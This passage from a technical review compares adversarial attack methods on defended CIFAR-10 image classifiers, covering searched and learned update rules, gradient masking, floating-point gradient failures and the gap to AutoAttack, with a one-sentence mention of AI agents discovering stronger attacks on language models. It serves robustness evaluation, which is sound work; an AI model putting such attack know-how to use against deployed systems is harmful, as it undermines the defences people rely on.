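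Random starting points also cause variation. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, ran a 20-step attack with a learned update rule four times on each of four defended networks. The runs on any one network differed by at most two images in 10,000. If the log rule and APGD vary as little, random starts alone would not explain the leads of seven to 11 images on four of the unseen networks, but they could account for most of the leads of zero to four images on the other four. The lead over PGD, at least 37 images, is well beyond the variation from random starts.

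### What the attacker carried over

Wang and colleagues do not say clearly whether they repeated the grid search for the step size η on each network. If they used one value chosen on Carmon2019 for all nine networks, both the formula and its step size transferred; otherwise, only the formula did. A search over nine widely spaced values leaves little room for overfitting, so repeating it on each network would narrow the claim but not undermine it.

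The comparison with PGD is also uncertain because the paper does not report PGD's step size, and a poorly chosen one would inflate the searched rule's lead. APGD sets its own step sizes, so it is the safer benchmark. The public code from Wang and colleagues resolves neither uncertainty, and its to-do list includes a "Reproducibility check".

It is also unclear how Wang and colleagues chose which of the search's finalists to report. If they used results from all nine networks, the eight not used in the search still influenced the choice, so they were not entirely unseen.

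Overfitting to particular images is a smaller concern, even though the search apparently drew its 5,200 images from the same test set as the final comparison. Yang and colleagues trained update rules on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and all four were similarly effective on the full set. Seeing more of the test images therefore helped these learned rules little, and it probably helps a five-node formula even less because the formula is less flexible.

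The similarity between the networks is a more serious limitation. All nine share the same general defence, dataset and budget. Six of the eight unseen networks are wide residual networks, like Carmon2019, and four of those share its depth and width.

The log rule kept its advantage across the architectures in this group. It led PGD by an average of 50 images on the four networks that share Carmon2019's architecture, and by 53 on the two ordinary residual networks. Its average leads over APGD were six and eight images, respectively. This is reasonable evidence that the rule does not depend on one architecture, but it does not show how the rule performs on wrapped defences, on other datasets or with other budgets.

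### Why a short formula can carry over

A searched rule can overfit only as far as it can store details of the search model, and a short formula can store very few. The search chose among at most 27 pieces at each of the three levels that shaped later candidates, then picked a winner from 128 scored rules. Those choices amount to about 21 bits of information, not counting the rules that the filters rejected. By comparison, a small neural network with 120 weights can store 3,840 bits at the usual 32 bits per weight.

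The log rule also helps because it does not depend on gradient scale. A new network affects the attack only through the pattern of signs, so the schedule of step lengths mainly has to suit the size of the permitted box and the number of steps, which were the same for all nine networks.

By the same argument, an attacker using the 4/255 budget common on ImageNet would have to halve η, because an unchanged η would make every move twice as large relative to the box. The formula could stay the same.

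Wang and colleagues compared two rules for training a small classifier on their digit task. One was a searched formula, and the other was a learned LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. They developed both rules on runs of 100 steps and tested them on runs of 1,000. The table gives the training loss summed over the test run, so lower is better.

| Update rule | Original classifier | Same classifier with a different activation function |
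|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 365 | 317 |
| LSTM | 301 | 791 |
| Searched formula | 238 | 238 |

The LSTM beat plain gradient descent on the original classifier but did far worse after one change to the architecture. It also lost its early lead when runs continued well beyond 100 steps. The formula's result barely changed. The LSTM still beat plain gradient descent on two other variants, one with more layers and one with a wider layer, so learned rules do not always fail on new models.

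Short formulas can also fail to transfer. On PubMed, a graph of linked medical papers, the standard training rule Adam reached 78.20% accuracy. A formula that Wang and colleagues had found on a much larger graph reached 77.12%, while one found by searching on PubMed itself reached 79.25%. They suggest that different graphs may need different rules because the links between items affect how the network learns.

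They made no such comparison for attacks. Searching directly on Engstrom2019 would show how many images the rule from Carmon2019 misses there. Without that search, the table shows that the rule works on other networks, but not that it is close to the best rule for them.

### Recurrent networks as update rules

Two years before the log rule, Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, replaced PGD's sign function with a small recurrent network. It keeps ten hidden numbers, h, for each pixel and computes

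new h = tanh(Ug + Wh), move = tanh(Vh),

where g is the pixel's gradient. U and V hold ten weights each and W holds 100, for a total of 120, and every pixel uses the same weights.

Xiong and Hsieh removed constant terms from the equations because a constant would keep changing a pixel after its gradient had fallen to zero at the best point. The log rule's common shift is a similar term, but it shrinks as the decay falls.

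The recurrent network and a classifier were trained together, in attacks of ten steps. The classifier's weights changed to lower the loss on altered images, while the recurrent network's weights changed to raise it. The trained rule was then used to attack other defended classifiers. The next table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers that share the VGG-16 architecture and were not used to train the rule. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and altered images. L2LDA trains against attacks from a convolutional network.

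| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | Learned rule, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Learned rule, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 42.32% | 41.07% | 40.75% | 40.70% |
| TRADES | 48.83% | 48.38% | 48.30% | 48.27% |
| L2LDA | 35.49% | 34.54% | 34.27% | 34.19% |
| TRADES with a learned attack | 50.23% | 49.49% | 49.42% | 49.28% |

When both ran for ten steps, the learned rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points more than PGD did. With 40 steps, it beat 100-step PGD by only 0.08 points, so its advantage was mostly speed. Xiong and Hsieh found that the gap in loss was widest during the first few steps.

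The log rule's lead might likewise be larger at 20 steps, the length used in its search, but the published results on unseen networks include only 100-step attacks.

Choosing better step lengths may explain much of the learned rule's gain. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, Xiong and Hsieh changed PGD only by having it test several step lengths at each step. This lowered a classifier's accuracy under attack from 87.33% to 86.09%. Such testing takes too much computation to repeat throughout adversarial training, so they trained a network to choose the moves.

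### Overfitting to the training defences

Yang and colleagues found that a learned rule can lose its advantage on a defence it did not train on, and they designed their method to prevent this. Their update rule is an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. They train it to raise the loss but subtract a penalty for departing from the sign step:

training score = Σ [loss at step t − 0.1 × ‖move − sign(g)‖²], summed over the steps.

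Without the penalty, training was slower and the final attack was weaker, so even a flexible learned rule did better when it stayed close to the sign rule.

The basic version trains on one defence at a time. In the model-agnostic version, each round of training divides four defended networks into three for practice and one for testing. The method first computes a trial update of the LSTM's weights φ from the practice networks,

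φ′ = φ + β∇J(φ; practice networks),

where J is the training score averaged over images and β is a step size for the weights. It then changes φ to increase

J(φ; practice networks) + J(φ′; test network).

The second term rewards changes that also help on a network left out of the trial update. The left-out network varies from round to round, so the LSTM is repeatedly trained to transfer to a new defence.

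The next table compares these results with PGD's on two defended networks, Pre-Training and FastAT. Every attack ran for 20 steps, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The transferred rules were trained on the same four other networks.

| Update rule | Pre-Training | FastAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.77% | 46.69% |
| LSTM trained on the target network itself | 56.63% | 46.54% |
| Best LSTM trained on a single other network | 56.84% | 46.77% |
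| LSTM trained on all four other networks together | 56.79% | 46.75% |
| Model-agnostic LSTM | 56.74% | 46.69% |

LSTMs trained on the target network beat PGD by about 15 images in 10,000. Those trained in the ordinary way on other networks did slightly worse than PGD. The model-agnostic method made up that deficit, but it beat PGD by only three images on one network and tied with it on the other. Yang and colleagues compare the three transferred versions with each other, which shows an improvement even though little or no advantage over PGD remained.

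FastAT uses the same training method and architecture as Wong2020Fast, on which the log rule beat PGD by 50 images. The LSTM gained only 15 images on FastAT, even after training on that network. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the experiments differ in the number of steps and other details.

The LSTM's limited step length could be one reason. Its output passes through a tanh function and is then scaled by a fixed step size of 2/255, so no pixel can move more than two levels in one step. This means the LSTM can only imitate PGD's steps or shorten them, while the log rule can move a pixel across the whole box in one of its early steps.

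The choice of training networks matters less when the attack is stronger. Yang and colleagues later gave each attack 100 steps and 20 varied starting points per image. With this setup, adding the model-agnostic LSTM lowered accuracy by an average of 0.12 points, both on the four training networks and on eight unseen ones. Using an LSTM trained separately for each target instead changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points. An attack needs to succeed from only one of the 20 starting points, so a slightly worse update rule changes the result very little.

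They also applied the same LSTM to three defended networks for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet. On each of the five, the full attack either matched AutoAttack or beat it by at most 0.05 points. They do not report results without the LSTM on these networks, so it is unclear whether the update rule itself carried over to the new datasets.

### Schedules for an attack without gradients

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) test transfer to unseen models more thoroughly in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*. They study Square Attack, which needs only the target's outputs. The attack recolours random squares of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss. Its hand-designed version starts with large squares and shrinks them on a fixed schedule.

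They replaced that schedule with a small neural network, which they call a controller. It receives the number of queries used so far and the share of recent changes that succeeded, and returns a square size. A second controller chooses colours in the same way. They trained both on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using attacks of 1,000 queries, and then attacked 16 other defended networks. They used different images for training and testing, and repeated the attacks with five random seeds.

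The controllers lowered measured robust accuracy by more than the better of two hand-made schedules. The average difference was

- 4.29 points with 500 queries,
- 3.87 points with 1,000 queries,
- 1.63 points with 2,500 queries, and
- 0.38 points with 5,000 queries.

With 500 queries, the gain was at least 3.1 points on every network. On the two networks reported in detail, the standard errors across seeds were at most about 0.2 points, so random variation cannot explain gains of this size. With 5,000 queries, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.0. The advantage shrank when the attack ran longer, as it did with the recurrent update rules.

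The controllers probably transfer well because they receive no information about the network's architecture, the size of its gradients or the contents of the image. A success rate of 20% means the same thing on any classifier. The controllers also worked on defended networks for other datasets. On an ImageNet network, they reduced measured accuracy from 54.6% to 52.5% with 500 queries and from 48.1% to 45.8% with 5,000, although they had been trained only on CIFAR-10.

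Most of the gain in short attacks came from choosing the size of the squares. On one defended network, the size controller alone lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 76.9% with 500 queries, and adding the colour controller made no further difference. The size controller shrank the squares more slowly when many changes were succeeding, an adjustment the log rule does not make. A rule can therefore adapt to the attack's progress and still transfer, provided the signal it uses means the same thing on every model.

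### Searching for whole attacks

Other searches combine complete attacks instead of designing an update rule. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for sequences in which each attack starts from the previous one's output. For l-infinity budgets, they chose from six attacks and varied the strength and number of steps of each. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, searched for sequences that left few images correctly classified and needed few gradient computations.

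The search on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network found a sequence of three attacks. The first two target each wrong class in turn, for 50 steps and then 25. The third compares logits and runs for 125 steps. The search took three days on one graphics card and used only training images, so the test images stayed unseen.

Mao and colleagues also reused this sequence on six other defended networks and compared it with a new search on each one. This comparison is missing for the log rule.

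| Defended network | Accuracy under the reused sequence | Accuracy under a newly searched sequence |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 51.19% | 51.10% |
| AdvPT | 54.82% | 54.69% |
| MMA | 40.87% | 40.69% |
| JEM | 7.47% | 7.28% |
| PCL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Semi-Adv | 59.45% | 59.38% |

Searching again on each target lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11 points (11 images in 10,000) more than reusing the rule did. Reuse therefore weakened the attack only slightly on these networks. But the difference is twice the log rule's average lead over APGD, so searching again could matter as much as the choice between those two rules.

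Despite the small loss, Mao and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that a sequence will transfer across defences, and they recommend starting with strong, varied attacks. If one attack in the sequence fails against a new defence, another may still succeed. A single update rule such as the log rule lacks this protection because it depends on one loss function and one source of gradients.

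A search can also use several models from the start. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes searches that score each candidate attack against a population of defences while the defences adapt to the attacks. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that attack algorithms discovered by AI agents outperformed existing ones on held-out targets across five models.

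The search for the log rule could have used several models with about the same amount of computing. Its main evaluation used 4,800 images on Carmon2019, which is roughly as much work as 1,200 images on each of four similar-sized networks. Including a different architecture and a different training method among the four would have lowered the scores of rules that suited only Carmon2019. The remaining networks in the table could then have served as a final test, provided they played no part in choosing the formula or its step size.

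## Gradient masking and how sign and log rules behave under it

Gradient masking occurs when a classifier has adversarial inputs within the perturbation budget but its gradients do not lead an attacker to them. Sign and log rules all take each pixel's direction from its gradient, so none can correct a misleading gradient. When the gradient is exactly zero, the sign rule stops, the searched log rule moves every pixel by the same amount, and log rescaling has no defined output.

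### Masking, robustness and weak attacks

Papernot and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways a gradient can be useless. It can be too small or too noisy, it can point in the wrong direction, or the loss can curve so unevenly that ordinary steps fail.

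A failed attack on an image has three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Is there an adversarial input in the box? | Do the gradients lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine robustness | No | There is nothing to find |
| Gradient masking | Yes | No |
| Weak attack | Yes | Yes, but the attack has too few steps or a poor step size |

Uesato and colleagues define obscurity as the gap between a model's worst-case loss and its loss under attack. A genuinely robust model has low obscurity because its worst-case loss is low. Gradient masking and weak attacks both produce high obscurity, but better tuning of the same gradient attack removes it only if the attack was weak.

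The boundary between masking and a weak attack also depends on the loss function. A network's cross-entropy gradients can be useless even when the gradient of a simple logit difference works well. A claim of masking should therefore specify which loss the attacker differentiated.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may rely on gradient masking even when its designers try to avoid it. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, not for networks that learn it in training.

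### What reaches the update rule

An update rule uses the gradient's values regardless of what caused them. The table shows what each rule does with four kinds of gradient. In the table, η is the step size and c is the log rule's decay, which falls from 1 to 0.

| Gradient | Sign rule | Searched log rule | Log rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, with correct signs | Normal step | Normal step | Normal step |
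| Wrong signs | Normal step the wrong way | Normal step the wrong way | Weighted step the wrong way |
| Random signs | Moves tend to cancel | Moves drift in one direction | Moves tend to cancel |
| Exactly zero everywhere | No movement | Every pixel moves by η log c | Undefined |

A gradient with the wrong sign has the same effect on an attack whether the computer calculated the gradient incorrectly or the loss rises locally in a direction that leads away from any adversarial input.

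### Non-differentiable and random defences

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows how many thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change to the pixel usually crosses no threshold, so the derivative is zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. PGD run directly through such an encoder would leave the image where it started.

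Athalye and colleagues call these gradients shattered. Their attack classifies the image with the real encoder but computes the gradient as if each jump were a smooth ramp. For a preprocessor that changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat it as changing nothing and use a derivative of 1. The resulting gradient has some wrong signs, but a sign attack can still work if they fall mostly on low-gradient pixels. A thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training had 50% accuracy under its designers' attack and 0% under Athalye and colleagues' attack.

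Another remedy estimates the gradient from the loss alone. Uesato and colleagues use a method called SPSA, which draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s and computes

ĝ = v × [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ,

then averages the result over many such vectors. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the difference can reveal a change in the loss that the derivative misses. Any of the update rules could use ĝ in place of the gradient.

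Randomised defences produce non-zero gradients that change each time the attacker computes them. One such defence resizes each image to a random size and adds random padding before classification, so the gradient for one size and padding may not suit the next. Attackers can address this by averaging gradients over several random choices, which estimates the gradient of the average loss. Against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough.

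Averaging gradient samples can make a sign rule more effective when the gradient is noisy. Suppose the noise in a pixel's gradient is Gaussian, with a standard deviation ten times the size of the gradient's true average. A single sample then has the correct sign 54% of the time, so on average the pixel makes 8% of the progress it would make with correct signs. Averaging ten samples raises the share of correct signs to 62% and the progress to 25%.

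Noise also causes a problem for the searched log rule because its downward moves are longer than its upward ones. If the signs are random, the sign rule's moves average zero, but the log rule's average is negative, so noise alone can darken the image. At step 10 of a 100-step attack with η = 0.01, the log rule's average move lowers a pixel by almost four levels.

### Vanishing gradients and enlarged logits

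Very deep calculations can make a gradient vanish by multiplying many small factors. If each of 100 layers halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size. 32-bit arithmetic can still store that number, so a sign rule takes a normal step. Log rescaling can also handle a uniformly tiny gradient, because standardising the logarithms removes its scale. But if each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.3, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

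Multiplying the logits by a constant can produce the same failure in a network of any depth. The scaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so the network has the same adversarial inputs as before. But it makes the softmax probabilities more extreme, and the cross-entropy gradient depends on those probabilities.

Suppose only one wrong class has a serious chance, and its logit is 2 below that of the correct class. In exact arithmetic, the gradient is

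p(rival) × (∇z(rival) − ∇z(correct)).

Standard code computes the two parts separately. The coefficient of ∇z(correct) is p(correct) − 1, and the coefficient of ∇z(rival) is p(rival). The next table shows how these coefficients change as the logits grow.

| Logits multiplied by | Margin between logits | Correct-class coefficient in 32-bit arithmetic | Rival coefficient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
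| 1 | 2 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The correct-class coefficient becomes zero at a margin of about 17, because 32-bit arithmetic then rounds p(correct) to exactly 1, and subtracting 1 leaves zero. The rival coefficient doesn't involve that subtraction, so it stays nonzero until it falls below the smallest positive 32-bit number, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. That happens at a margin of about 103, or about 87 on hardware that treats the smallest numbers as zero.

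Between the two thresholds, the gradient is nonzero but can have wrong signs, so a check for zero gradients would miss the error. Suppose raising a pixel increases the correct class's logit by 3 and the rival's by 2. Lowering the pixel would then help the rival overtake the correct class. But the computed gradient is missing the correct-class part and includes only the rival's increase, so both the sign rule and the searched log rule raise the pixel.

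Croce and Hein showed the problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant did not change the network's decisions, but it restored the gradients and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, enlarges the logits through training. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first network with the same architecture. Both networks divide their logits by a temperature, for example 30, during training, but the deployed network skips this division. A logit margin that was 4 after division therefore becomes 120 in use.

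*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that defensive distillation shrank gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰ and presented this as lower sensitivity to adversarial changes. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that the loss gradient for the correct class often becomes too small for a 32-bit number to represent. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced the inputs to the softmax function and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of handwritten digits.

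### What each rule does with a zero

When every gradient is zero, sign(0) = 0 and PGD stays at its starting point. APGD also stays there, because its momentum comes only from earlier movement. The searched log rule keeps moving because its formula becomes

log(|c + 0|) = log c,

which is negative for any c between 0 and 1. The table compares this move with the rule's normal moves in a 100-step attack with cosine decay, before multiplication by η.

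| Step | Positive gradient | Negative gradient | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.681 | −3.710 | −0.025 |
| 50 | +0.405 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 90 | +0.024 | −0.025 | −3.710 |
| 99 | +0.0002 | −0.0002 | −8.307 |

The decay shrinks normal steps as the attack proceeds, but it enlarges zero-gradient steps. With η = 0.01 and a start at the original image, every pixel has fallen by the full eight levels by step 33. The other two published versions of the rule also reduce to the logarithm of their decay when the gradient is zero, so they drift in the same way. If the code subtracts the update instead of adding it, the image brightens.

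This movement contains no information about the network. It could still make the attack seem to overcome the masking, since a few images may change class when they become uniformly darker, while PGD finds no adversarial examples. The drift could also move an image out of a flat region to a point where the gradient is useful again, but a random starting point can do the same without favouring darker images.

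If the gradient is zero at only some pixels, the sign rule leaves those pixels unchanged and moves the rest. The searched log rule moves the zero-gradient pixels too, and late in the attack it moves them much farther than pixels with useful gradients. On a partly masked network, the log rule could therefore undo some of its own progress.

Log rescaling fails more completely because it takes log₂|g|, which is minus infinity at zero. A single zero spoils the whole image, because it makes the mean used to standardise the logarithms infinite too. In *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Han and colleagues say that zeros rarely occur in real gradients. That is reasonable for the undefended surrogates they mostly use, but it does not hold for a masked network.

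The usual repair is to add a small constant before taking the logarithm. This avoids the infinity but changes the other weights. Suppose half the gradients are zero, the rest are near 0.001, and the constant is 10⁻¹². The gap between the two groups dominates the standard deviation, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient gets a weight of about 1.46, and log rescaling becomes a slightly longer sign step. If all the gradients are zero, the standard deviation is also zero, and the code needs a second constant to avoid dividing by zero.

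An undefined update can also produce a false success. The computer stores the result as "not a number", which spreads through the image and the network's logits. The program may still return a class label, and if that label differs from the correct one, code that doesn't check for invalid values will count the broken image as an adversarial example.

### Remedies for floating-point error

With more precise numbers, the coefficients still become zero, but at a larger margin. The next table gives the approximate margin for each format if the entire softmax calculation uses it.

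| Number format | Correct-class coefficient becomes zero | Rival coefficient becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 103 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 744 |

Changing the loss is more reliable. An attacker can maximise the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, which involves no exponentials. Multiplying the logits by a constant then multiplies the gradient by the same constant, and a sign rule ignores the change unless the numbers overflow. Croce and Hein go further and divide by another difference between logits:

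DLR = −(z(y) − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

A constant factor cancels from this ratio, which is the logit-based loss they use in APGD.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step. If Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, they use

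L(t* z / Δ, y),

and treat Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. Before a successful attack, they choose t* to maximise (t/Δ)(1 − p(correct)), which makes the important part of the gradient as large as possible relative to rounding error. With a single rival, t* works out at about 1.28. An earlier version used 1, which gives a value only about 3% below the maximum and helps to explain why the two versions perform almost equally well.

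They tested the same defence by Atzmon and colleagues, which classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.12% when the attack used cross-entropy loss and 40.12% when the attack also rescaled the logits, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. Using the plain logit difference as the loss gave 40.07%, so avoiding the exponentials worked just as well as rescaling the logits.

Yu and colleagues' other results can be compared with those of the searched log rule, because six of their networks match ones in the nine-model comparison. They ran 100 sign steps with cosine decay and momentum, and kept the strongest example found. Their cross-entropy attack has no logarithm in its update rule. The next table shows success rates calculated from robust accuracy under their attacks.

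| Network | Searched log rule | Decayed sign steps, ordinary cross-entropy | Decayed sign steps, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 38.35% | 38.40% | 40.30% |
| Gowal2020, WRN-70-16 | 32.00% | 32.04% | 34.05% |
| Gowal2020, WRN-28-10 | 34.34% | 34.41% | 37.06% |
| Sehwag2020 | 40.46% | 40.47% | 42.64% |
| Wu2020 | 36.78% | 36.82% | 39.91% |
| Wong2020Fast | 54.19% | 54.25% | 56.43% |

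Decayed sign steps matched or slightly beat the log rule on all six networks, with an average lead of between four and five images in 10,000. This supports the explanation that shrinking steps, not the logarithm, produced most of the log rule's gain over PGD. The comparison does not isolate the effect of decay, because the attack with decayed sign steps also used momentum and the two results come from separate experiments.

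Rescaling the logits had a much larger effect, raising the success rate by 1.9 to 3.1 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to smaller rounding errors, an explanation that fits the network with vanished gradients but is less convincing for these six. If rounding were the main problem, the plain logit difference should work equally well, but it raised the success rate by only 1.1 points on Carmon2019 and slightly lowered it on Wong2020Fast. Rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives each rival class, which probably explains much of the improvement.

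### Loss terms that cancel

A gradient can be accurate and non-zero but still unhelpful to an attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem for the loss z(max) − z(y), where z(max) is the largest wrong logit and z(y) is the correct one. One part of the gradient raises the wrong logit, and the other lowers the correct one. If the two parts oppose each other at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel moves.

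In their illustration, the attacker can move a single input, which starts at 0, anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving towards 2 lowers the correct logit, while moving towards −2 raises the wrong one. The correct logit has the larger gradient, so the overall gradient points towards 2, where the classifier is still right. The classifier makes its mistake near −2, and an attacker who ignored the correct logit would move in that direction.

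Ma and colleagues measure the problem using the gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs and group them by which part is larger. They then sum the absolute values of the combined gradient within each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller.

Suppose raising the wrong logit gives gradients of (−1, 2, 1) for three pixels, and lowering the correct logit gives (4, −1, 1). The combined gradient is (3, 1, 2). The two parts oppose each other on the first two pixels, where the combined values are 3 and 1, so the ratio is 3. A high ratio is a warning, but it does not measure robustness, because the balance can change during the attack.

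All the update rules would raise the first pixel, and log rescaling would move it farther than the other pixels because it has the largest combined gradient. The attacker needs to change the loss rather than the update rule. Ma and colleagues still use sign steps, but they take the first 20 of 100 steps on one part of the loss, alternating between the parts from one restart to the next, and the other 80 on the full loss.

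The new attack was tested on 17 adversarially trained networks. On six of them, measured accuracy was more than two points lower under the new attack than under the best of four other single attacks. On a network called Adv-Interp, accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under the new attack. The advantage over stronger combinations of attacks was much smaller. An ensemble that included the new method lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack, which already attacks each wrong class separately.

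Label smoothing is one likely cause of imbalance. It trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class instead of all of it to the correct one, which can flatten the wrong-class logits. When Ma and colleagues added it to an otherwise undefended network, accuracy rose from 0% to 10.86% under PGD but stayed at 0% under their own attack. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but barely changed it under their attack (44.70% without smoothing, 44.54% with it).

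### Masking learned from single-step training

Adversarial training can cause masking when it uses a weak attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a network can lower its training loss on single-step examples in two ways. It can become robust throughout the box, or it can make the single-step attack produce weak examples, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

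The second outcome requires only a sharp bend in the loss near the original image. The gradient there is accurate in a tiny neighbourhood but a poor guide to the rest of the box, and a single long sign step follows it for the whole distance. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found a large gap between the losses reached by FGSM and PGD once such masking had developed, but the gap stayed small in a network trained with PGD.

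Tramèr and colleagues examined Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, after single-step adversarial training. On average, a single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss found by an iterative attack, compared with 19% on an ordinary version of the network. Yet the average gradient was larger after adversarial training, at 0.17 instead of 0.10. The masking therefore came from gradients that pointed in misleading directions, not from vanishing gradients, so rescaling the logits would not have removed it.

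A small random step before the gradient calculation helped the attacker get past the bend in the loss surface. With a perturbation budget of 16/256, an ordinary single-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% on the trained network. Using half the budget for a random step and the other half for a sign step raised this to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random step produced 58.3%, so the first gradient was a worse starting direction than a random one.

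The searched log rule would probably escape this kind of masking too, because its first step is large, even though it isn't well informed. With η = 0.01, that step sends every pixel with a negative gradient to the lower edge of the box. The attack then computes its next gradient well outside the bend and can correct its mistakes. PGD gets the same benefit from a random start. Croce and Hein similarly explain the success of very large fixed steps on some masked networks as a kind of informed random search.

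Log rescaling usually takes its gradients from a surrogate, so masking affects its steps only when it is in the surrogate, not the target. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, Inception-v4, an undefended network, had an error rate of 39.2% on single-step examples made on ordinary Inception-v3 and 31.1% on those made on the masked version. To reduce masking, they trained the network partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, because it cannot weaken those examples as it trains. A single step then reached between 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%, which shows weaker masking, but the network was still not robust to iterative white-box attacks.

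## When a transfer result shows masking and when it shows robustness

On all nine defended networks in the published test, AutoAttack breaks some images that the searched log rule leaves correctly classified. These images make up 2.1% to 3.2% of the test set on eight networks and 5.4% on the ninth, Wang2020. Where detailed results exist, nearly all of the difference comes from AutoAttack's loss function. Those networks' gradients lead to adversarial inputs, and most of their measured robustness appears genuine. Some other defences score just as well against a single gradient attack but have almost no robustness. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator needs several attacks that fail for different reasons.

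### How far the log rule falls short of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks. Each one runs only on the images that survived the attacks before it.

1. APGD climbs the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps.
2. APGD runs again for each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that compares that class's logit with the correct one.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a given error, then checks whether it fits the budget.
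4. Square Attack runs its gradient-free random search for up to 5,000 queries.

For a target class t, the loss in the second attack is

−(z(y) − z(t)) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits).

Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so a careless choice of step size cannot weaken the test.

Croce and colleagues list the resulting robust accuracy of every network in RobustBench. The success rates in the table are 100 minus these figures, which makes them comparable with those of the log rule. RobustBench records the lowest accuracy known for each network, so a few figures may come from an attack slightly stronger than AutoAttack.

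| Network | Robust accuracy in RobustBench | AutoAttack success rate | Log rule success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 (search model) | 59.53% | 40.47% | 38.35% | 2.12 |
| Gowal2020, WRN-70-16 | 65.87% | 34.13% | 32.00% | 2.13 |
| Gowal2020, WRN-34-20 | 56.82% | 43.18% | 40.50% | 2.68 |
| Gowal2020, WRN-28-10 | 62.76% | 37.24% | 34.34% | 2.90 |
| Sehwag2020 | 57.14% | 42.86% | 40.46% | 2.40 |
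| Wu2020 | 60.04% | 39.96% | 36.78% | 3.18 |
| Wang2020 | 56.29% | 43.71% | 38.27% | 5.44 |
| Engstrom2019 | 49.25% | 50.75% | 48.32% | 2.43 |
| Wong2020Fast | 43.21% | 56.79% | 54.19% | 2.60 |
| Mean of the eight unseen networks | 56.42% | 43.58% | 40.61% | 2.97 |

The average gap is more than five times the log rule's lead over PGD and more than 50 times its lead over APGD.

Wang2020 classifies 87.50% of clean test images correctly, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify images it otherwise gets right, amounting to 31.21% of the test set. The log rule misses about one in six of the images that AutoAttack breaks, compared with one in 14 on Carmon2019. This difference changes the ranking of the two defences. Wang2020 looks marginally more robust than Carmon2019 under the log rule, at 61.73% against 61.65%, but is more than three points less robust under AutoAttack.

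### The loss matters more than the update rule

Croce and Hein published detailed results for three of the nine networks. The next table gives the accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD figures use a step size of ε/4 (two levels) and no momentum.

| Attack | Carmon2019 | Engstrom2019 | Wong2020Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rule, cross-entropy, one run | 61.65% | 51.68% | 45.81% |
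| PGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 61.86% | 51.90% | 45.93% |
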